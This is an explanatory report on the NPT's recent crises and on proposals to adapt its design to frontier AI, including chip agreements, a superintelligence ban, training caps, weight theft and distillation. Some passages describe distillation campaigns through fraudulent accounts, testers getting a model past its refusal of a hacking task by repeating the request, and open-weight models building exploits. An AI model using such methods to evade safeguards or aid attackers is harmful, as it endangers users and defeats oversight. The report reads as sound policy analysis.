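In Verdier's terms, the exporters had lowered the penalty for staying out of the treaty. This would have mattered a great deal in 1975, when dozens of countries were still deciding whether to join. By 2008 almost every country had joined, and no member left in the hope of a similar deal. The deal mainly weakened the claim that the rules applied to friends and opponents alike.

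### Israel and the Middle East resolution

Israel has never joined the NPT and does not publicly acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Arab governments regard the 1995 resolution on a Middle Eastern zone free of such weapons as part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. Egypt, which has pressed this case hardest, argues that members of the treaty accept inspection while their only nuclear-armed neighbour rejects the treaty and resists any pressure to join it.

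Israel replies that peace and mutual recognition must come before disarmament in the region. It also points out that Iraq, Libya and Iran were members of the treaty when they began secret nuclear work, so a neighbour's signature gives it little security. In 2010 the review conference called for a regional meeting on the zone in 2012. In November 2012 the United States, one of the meeting's sponsors, announced that it would not take place.

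### North Korea's exit

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, despite its 1994 promise to freeze its nuclear plants. The United States and its partners stopped delivering fuel oil under the 1994 agreement. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day.

Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea argued that it had already given nearly all of this notice in 1993, when it suspended its first withdrawal with one day left. Most governments rejected this argument, but it stopped mattering once another three months had passed. North Korea blamed its withdrawal on American hostility, citing President Bush's description of it as part of an "axis of evil". The United States thought North Korea was already breaking the treaty and was using the exit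 clause to escape the consequences. The members never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the UN's count of 191 parties still includes North Korea.

This was roughly the "nuclear pregnancy" that a State Department analyst had warned of in 1968. About 8,000 used fuel rods had been stored under IAEA seals since 1994. After the inspectors left, North Korea extracted their plutonium, and it tested its first weapon in October 2006. SIPRI estimates that the country now has about 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

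Several governments proposed measures to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, such as requiring a departing state to return equipment it had bought for peaceful use. In 2009 the Security Council declared that a state that withdrew would remain responsible for violations it had committed as a member. Many non-aligned countries opposed tighter rules in the treaty itself because they regarded withdrawal as a sovereign right and one of their few remaining forms of leverage.

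### Why the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 failed

Review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so a single government can prevent agreement. The 2015 draft would have required the UN Secretary-General to convene the delayed Middle East conference by March 2016, whether or not Israel had agreed to the agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected it. In August 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, which Russian troops had occupied since March.

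The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the United Nations. On 28 February, the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time in eight months. The dispute came up on the conference's opening day, when the United States objected at length to the non-aligned countries' nomination of Iran as one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

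Viet circulated a draft early to leave time for bargaining, then cut it from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' record of the closing meeting, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists the deletions, which included criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START, the principle that a permanent treaty does not mean permanent possession of nuclear weapons, and a passage on keeping those weapons under human control. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, even while they quarrelled about each other's weapons. But supporters of the test ban kept it in the text despite American efforts to remove it.

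Viet also removed paragraphs that one government or another would not accept. He cut references to North Korea's weapons and to safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently at Russia's insistence, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European governments. He also cut a paragraph on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries, an issue that no longer involved only NATO because Russia and Belarus now say that Russian nuclear weapons are in Belarus.

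At midnight before the last day, only one paragraph was still in brackets, which mark disputed text. It expressed general concern about breaches of safeguards agreements and ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft had dropped language condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The draft kept a broader passage on attacks against peaceful nuclear facilities, but that passage named no attacker.

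Both sides had serious arguments, and a conference that named Iran but not its attackers would have given a one-sided account. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement in June 2025, and Iran had been enriching uranium far beyond the level its power reactor needed. American delegates asked what a review of the treaty was for if it could not mention this. Iran answered that the United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside it, had bombed sites that were open to inspectors. At the time of the first attacks, the head of the IAEA had said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

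Viet announced that there was no agreement and did not submit the text to the conference, which would have forced a country to object in public. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) explains that Iran would have objected if the sentence on Iran stayed in, and the United States would have objected if it was removed. Viet told reporters afterwards that "I wanted to maintain my neutrality", and that the Iran paragraph was a very important reason for the impasse but not the only one.

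The American delegate said he had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the members hostage. He then proposed that the members adopt the section on improving the review process separately. Japan supported him, but Russia and China refused to take one part out of a package. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Iran also opposed the separate adoption. The members did agree to meet again in 2031.

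*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and that review conferences should therefore not focus on such issues. This describes the last day of each conference well enough. But by May 2026 the compromise text promised so little on disarmament that, by Elbahtimy's account, many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed. Leaving Iran out might have produced an agreed document, but the nuclear powers had already removed most of their own obligations from the text.

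### Iran's standing under the treaty

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and is still a non-nuclear-weapon state bound by its safeguards agreement. In 2002 an opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent uranium-235, which is close to weapons grade.

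The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites and that Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

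The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day.

Iran says that normal inspection is impossible while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, and that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow, according to a confidential IAEA report quoted in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argues in PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring blames the victim.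 The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit. After two wars, Iran understandably fears that inspectors' findings could help someone choose targets. But the treaty has no exception for a country under threat, and every month without access makes it harder to establish where the uranium went.

Iran may also leave the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided and that its choice would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). On 23 November a senior member of parliament said that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited a decision by the authorities, according to *Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT*, by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). Russia and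 China do not support withdrawal, according to Melnikova's *Do Not Expect Iran to Leave the NPT Soon* (2026), so the powers that quarrelled in New York still agree on this point.

### Legitimacy and the number of nuclear states

The treaty's reputation has suffered far more than its main result, which is that few countries have nuclear weapons. Eight countries had them or could quickly assemble them in 1995, and nine have them in 2026, with North Korea the only addition. Over the same 31 years, members failed to reach agreement at three review conferences in a row, 122 states voted for a rival treaty, and the last limits on the two largest arsenals expired.

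Some officials expect the second kind of damage to follow from the first. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the May conference that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force. She also warned the nuclear powers that if they neglected Article VI, they should not assume other states would keep their own promises. Elbahtimy thinks people who say failed conferences do not matter are deceiving themselves, because a treaty depends on its members' willingness to keep investing in it.

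The record since 1995 only partly supports this warning. Ireland, Mexico and South Africa have complained about Article VI for decades without showing any interest in building a bomb. Countries that do discuss getting one mostly cite their security. SIPRI reports debates in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East about relying more on nuclear weapons, while American relations with allies are worsening. If security guarantees restrained countries as much as the historical studies suggest, doubts about those guarantees could increase the number of nuclear states more directly than another review conference that fails to agree on a document. The attacks on Iran could have a similar effect, since governments may conclude that submitting sites to inspection offers no protection and that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, was safer.

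Resentment has most clearly harmed inspection. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil ruled out new non-proliferation commitments until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Egypt will not accept stricter rules while Israel stays outside the treaty. Neither country has signed the Additional Protocol, so IAEA inspectors in both countries still work mainly with the rights they had before the discoveries in Iraq.

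## Proposals to adapt the treaty to AI, 2023 to 2026

### The first proposals

In spring 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, founders of OpenAI, called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at every mental task (Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In a journal published by CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade, Backovsky and Bryson listed the AI experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among the idea's supporters, and several nuclear specialists, including Ian Stewart and Matt Korda, among its critics.

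Supporters mostly admired the IAEA's inspections. An essay in Lawfare, for example, suggested using the agency's methods to detect unauthorised projects to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area. But the IAEA checks commitments that states have made in other agreements, chiefly the NPT. An AI agency would also need commitments to check, and later proposals suggested some.

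O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", takes its name from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. According to Hatz, its members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits widely, and keeping essential inputs such as advanced chips from states that stayed out. The last commitment owes more to the Nuclear Suppliers Group than to Atoms for Peace, which spread nuclear technology.

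In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three kinds of regime. The first, which they call "NPT+", would allow only limited spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. The second would rely on verified limits. The third, an international monopoly, revives the idea behind the Baruch Plan. It would need less invasive monitoring than the others but might erode national sovereignty. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which regime was most feasible.

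They also found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The NPT is not an example, because it restricted what other states could acquire and left the superpowers free to keep improving their own weapons. This lack of precedent is a serious problem for the more ambitious AI proposals, which would have the leaders stop.

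### Chips in return for regulation

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has designed an agreement that stays close to the NPT's exchange of technology for inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another:

- National regulators would require companies to give notice of frontier training runs, later to submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually to obtain approval.
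- An International AI Agency would check that national rules met common safeguards, and would in time try out inspections of data centres.
- A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training in a joint project with companies.

The rules would apply above a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny by 2024. Governments would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but developers often learn this only after training. To stop chips from being diverted, the Secure Chips Agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own number. It would then add records of each transfer, random audits and security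 features on the chips.

Other countries would receive chips, but a state without certified rules would get no advanced ones. The agency would also promote research and access to AI. In Verdier's terms, the founders would reward states for joining by supplying goods and penalize them for staying out by withholding the same goods. Nuclear exporters adopted a comparable condition only in 1992, but Belfield would require certification from the start.

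Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Frontier training is also hard to hide. If training runs kept growing at the same rate until 2030, a single run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much power as a city of a million people uses. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such concentrations of hardware unnecessary.

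The politics are harder. The chip agreement would build on existing export controls, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the allied project. With the NPT, two adversaries first settled the central articles and then persuaded their allies. China would have reason to see an agreement that began with the allies as a way to preserve an American lead, which is how Molotov saw the Baruch Plan.

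### A ban governed by two rivals

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, have written the most complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would bar every member, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence until the dangers were under control, which the researchers think could take decades.

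MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as a bilateral agreement because the United States and China lead the world in AI "by a substantial margin". Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

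The draft sets limits on the computation used in training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
| between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for medical technology |
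| more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal under these limits. The ban would start at a hundredth of the threshold for Belfield's regulations.

To enforce the limits, members would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic rate, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴. A small undeclared group of chips could therefore carry out a run that should have been reported, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

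Limits on chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in just over four years, and someone could then train it on 16 chips in a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it, and research into better AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

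An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body that coordinates inspections, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could attend review conferences every three years and suggest amendments, but the council could change the treaty without their consent. Under the NPT, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

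Either founder could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because such inspections would need the council's consensus. Baruch had insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment. Scher and colleagues rely instead on whistleblowers, who would be offered protection and asylum, and on each government's intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

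Members could continue to use chips under supervision, run existing models and buy new chips. States outside the treaty would normally be refused chips and the equipment to make them. Before leaving, a member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger groups of chips. North Korea left the NPT with 8,000 fuel rods still on its territory, and this clause is meant to prevent the AI equivalent.

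To enforce the treaty, a member could sabotage the computers of any state if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack only after it had begun. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove intent, an advantage it shares with Baruch's plan.

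Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 attacks on Iranian nuclear plants as a precedent for such enforcement. Such attacks can also undermine inspections. Inspectors have since lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, and a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to keep them out.

### How a limit would end

A permanent limit on AI could mean giving up large benefits, whereas a permanent ban on nuclear weapons gives up little. Governments will therefore want to know when an AI limit would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a cap on training computation signed by the NATO countries and China.

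Finke looked at earlier arms and environmental agreements, including the NPT, and found that none states what must be achieved for the treaty to end. Their exit provisions mainly cover members that want to leave early. An AI agreement would need what Finke calls relaxation conditions, which would allow the cap to rise step by step.

A good condition would show accurately whether the danger had passed and let members tell when someone had met it. These aims conflict. Everybody can see when a fixed term has run out, but the date is no evidence of safety, and companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research would be a better guide but is harder to judge. In one test that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened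 the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a condition based on the first result would have been met too early.

Some actors would also try to manipulate the conditions. Companies that wanted to resume development would work towards meeting the conditions as written, whether or not that made AI safer. If the cap could rise only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap in place could cause an accident.

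Finke would impose the cap first and settle the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would have to address AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members had not agreed by then, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

This puts any government that wants to resume development in a strong position, since it can refuse every proposed condition and wait. The drafters of the NPT avoided this problem by giving the extension conference no power to end the treaty. But a government that doubts the danger of AI would be more willing to sign for five years than for several decades.

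Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice if, in the NPT's language, extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Finke bases this period on a hypothetical case in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre to house the chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to respond. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice, not the six months Finke gives.

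The periods differ, four months versus twelve, because the two designs guard against different dangers. Finke wants members to be able to leave quickly if an outsider catches up. Scher and colleagues see the departing member as the danger and want time to remove its chips. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

### Why rivals might agree

These designs assume that the United States and China would want to hold back. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country.

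Verdier's model of the NPT helps to show what this would require. In it, a country builds the bomb whenever the strategic gain, z, exceeds the cost, c. The same reasoning would predict a race to build AI. But suppose that racing also exposes a country to harm from its own technology, with an expected loss of r. The country then does better to hold back if

r > z − c

For example, if the gain is 12 and the cost is 3, r must exceed 9. Nuclear weapons endangered their owners mainly through what rivals might do in response, so r was small. People who fear losing control of superintelligence think r is very large, and even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would outweigh most strategic gains.

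Each government acts on its own estimate of r, so one that thinks the risk is small will race even if it is wrong. Finke assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

A government that wanted to hold back would still need to know that its rival was doing the same. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their model is broader than MIRI's draft because it includes deployment, whereas the draft concentrates on training. Scher and colleagues say that controlling how people use finished models would require more invasive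 measures, and would become necessary if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### The designs beside the NPT

The table compares the three most detailed designs with the NPT.

| Function | NPT | Belfield: chip agreement | Scher and colleagues: superintelligence ban | Finke: temporary cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | five states may have nuclear weapons | none; states qualify through certified rules | nobody may build superintelligence, but two states govern at first | none; one cap for all members |
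| No transfer | no nuclear weapons to anyone | no advanced chips to uncertified states | chips and chipmaking equipment normally denied to outsiders | no separate rule |
| Inspection | IAEA, required only in non-nuclear-weapon states | a new international agency | a technical body, American and Chinese inspectors, and intelligence services | relies on methods that others have proposed |
| Shared benefits | peaceful nuclear technology | chips, research and access to AI | supervised use of chips and existing models | none until the cap rises |
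| Leaders' own restraint | negotiations in good faith, with no deadline | national regulation, with no fixed ceiling | a ban from the start | a cap from the start |
| Review | conferences about every five years | controls tighten in planned phases | conferences every three years | members agree on conditions for raising the cap within five years |
| Exit | three months' notice | no advanced chips without certification | twelve months' notice, and loss of larger chip groups | four months' notice |

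All three designs drop the closed list of states that may possess the technology. Such a list was easy to define in 1968, because a nuclear explosion is a single event with a date and five countries had already caused one. Frontier AI has no equivalent event, and companies own most of the models. Scher and colleagues also dropped the list because they think one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everybody, so they could not license even the United States to build one. Their draft still creates two classes of state, but the privileged class gets a seat on the council rather than the right to possess the technology.

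Belfield sets no fixed limit on the leaders because the proposal aims to make frontier development secure and share its benefits, which requires someone to keep developing. The lack of a limit would probably make the proposal easier for Washington to accept. It would also invite the complaint that non-nuclear states have made about Article VI for more than fifty years, that the leaders regulate everyone's access while setting the terms for themselves.

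Finke's proposal has no separate rule against transfers and offers outsiders no benefits, partly because the paper is about how a cap ends and takes its restrictions largely from Scher and colleagues. But the omission would matter in a real negotiation, because countries with no frontier companies would be asked to support a limit without getting anything in return. The NPT's negotiators needed Articles IV and V to win the votes of countries without nuclear weapons.

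Scher and colleagues drop the NPT's easy exit and its tolerance of a few holdouts. The NPT survived the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean bombs, but their treaty would fail if a single state built superintelligence, so it needs much more inspection and force than the NPT has. Their draft takes its preamble and withdrawal clause from the NPT, but it is closer to the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union refused, in how it controls research and authorizes punishment in advance.

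### Is the comparison useful?

Hatz found the 43 works in the review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language studies. They cover the early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. Critics of the comparison make several common objections:

- AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy.
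- Software is hard to detect and monitor.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology.
- It changes faster than institutions can respond.
- Governments disagree about the danger, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has brought them together.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a version of this criticism, pointing out that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

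Hatz accepts that the differences are large but replies that most of the 43 works do not depend on close similarity. Some borrow concepts. For example, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others draw warnings from failure. One study notes that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime American bomb project, and concludes that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. A third group uses the plans of 1946 to show that governments have seriously considered radical forms of control.

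This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, and the second use is the most convincing. A failed policy can hold lessons for a different technology if the cause of the failure is present in both cases. The third use is weaker because the Baruch Plan shows only that governments will discuss giving up control of a weapon. Hatz's method also favours the comparison, because it excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Short critical articles are more likely to fail that test than long studies by people who found the history useful.

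Aaron Scher is also cautious about precedents. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he said they show that governments have done something similar "to some extent", but warned against concluding that such a treaty would be normal or that anyone knows how to make it work.

The objection about general-purpose technology assumes that nuclear technology came with a clear line between peaceful and military use. Burr and other historians have published records that show diplomats negotiating that line. The diplomats classed nuclear explosives for digging canals as military, but enrichment and plutonium separation as peaceful if inspectors were present. The dispute over Iran is still partly about whether enrichment should count as peaceful.

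Negotiators could set a similar limit for AI, and one proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to revise it more often, because the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little.

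## Where the comparison fails because software can be copied

If someone has taken 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, the next stocktaking will show that it is missing, but a similar check can't detect that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original file is unchanged. The owner may notice the copying in network records or see the model turn up elsewhere, but may never find out.

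A thief who steals plutonium also needs about 8 more kilograms for each additional bomb. Someone with a copied file can make as many more copies as they have storage for, and so can everyone who receives one.

The files are large but can be copied quickly over a fast connection. A model's size is its number of parameters, the learned numbers in the weights file. If each of a trillion parameters takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second transfers it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. The table applies the same arithmetic to three open-weight models released in the second half of 2026. The sizes come from the technology investor Tunguz and from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

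| Model | Parameters | File size at one byte each | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, from Thinking Machines | 975 billion | 0.98 terabytes | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Ergo, from Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 terabytes | 15 minutes | 24 hours |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 2.8 terabytes | 37 minutes | 62 hours |

Nuclear technology also includes information that people can copy. Like copying model weights, stealing enrichment know-how for Pakistan in the 1970s left nothing missing from an inventory, but Pakistan still had to build centrifuges and look abroad for parts, which drew attention. Model weights are closer to a finished product than to a design, because anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can start using the model almost at once.

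### Published weights

Most copying of AI models is legal because the developers invite it. Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published the weights of leading models, and Western companies have too. The French company Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, according to The Next Web, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

Raschka measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking each open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November, and Ergo was 175 days behind on its release. The lag has not shrunk steadily, since Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

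Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with unpublished questions. The unpublished tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

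Average scores matter less for security than particular dangerous skills, such as hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate within the newer range.

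The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block accounts, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this for the copies, and users can remove safeguards trained into the model. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible". Its testers had little need to remove safeguards from DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, they repeated the request a few times until it complied.

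Open-weight models are capable enough for copying to matter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from October 2026 in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made closed models profitable, whereas nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for such work in 2025.

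The United States has twice considered restricting who can obtain AI models and decided against it both times. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required buyers and countries to accept security conditions to get the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The government announced on 13 May that it was dropping the rule, two days before exporters would have had to comply with most of it, according to the law firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In 2026 Washington debated and rejected a ban on open-weight models, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software.

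### Theft

Closed weights stay closed only while the developer can prevent theft. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached level 3, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or a dishonest employee, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

Companies have had two years to improve since then, but attackers also have better tools. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since it began testing. It also tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model stalled around step 11. The network had no active defenders, and an AI developer's network would be harder to attack, so the tests are evidence of a growing threat but don't prove that anyone could steal frontier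 weights this way.

The size of the file helps the defender somewhat. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to 1 megabit a second, copying a terabyte would take about three months. An employee with physical access could still carry the weights out on a portable drive.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a copier extract a model's abilities without breaking in, because it needs only the model's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

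A single request of this kind looks harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

People disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, an American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. American officials and Anthropic, which supports export controls, have an interest in the first view because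 it would mean that China's progress doesn't show the controls have failed.

Recent delays suggest that distillation does matter. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that similar safeguards slowed Moonshot, which then began distilling models from those two companies. These reports rely on anonymous sources, but they fit a pattern from the 1970s, when one reactor exporter with looser conditions could undo the others' restraint. One AI developer with weaker safeguards can do the same.

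Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer still needs chips to train the new model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Chinese model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that relying too heavily on the technique could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. If the leading companies stopped improving their models, distillation alone would bring followers close to those models' level but probably not far beyond it.

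### Published methods and falling training costs

A developer with no access to anyone's weights or answers can still read how others trained their models. Reuters based its account of distillation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. One, from February 2026, explains how to use an OpenAI model to teach a smaller model to coordinate teams of AI agents. Developers can also learn how a model is built from its published weights. But some know-how stays private. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases, and none included the full recipe for the training data.

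Better methods also make any cap on training computation less effective over time, because they reduce the computation needed for the same performance. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold reduction each year, but Epoch AI data on individual models show that it can be much larger.

| Model | Release | Training computation (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
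| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
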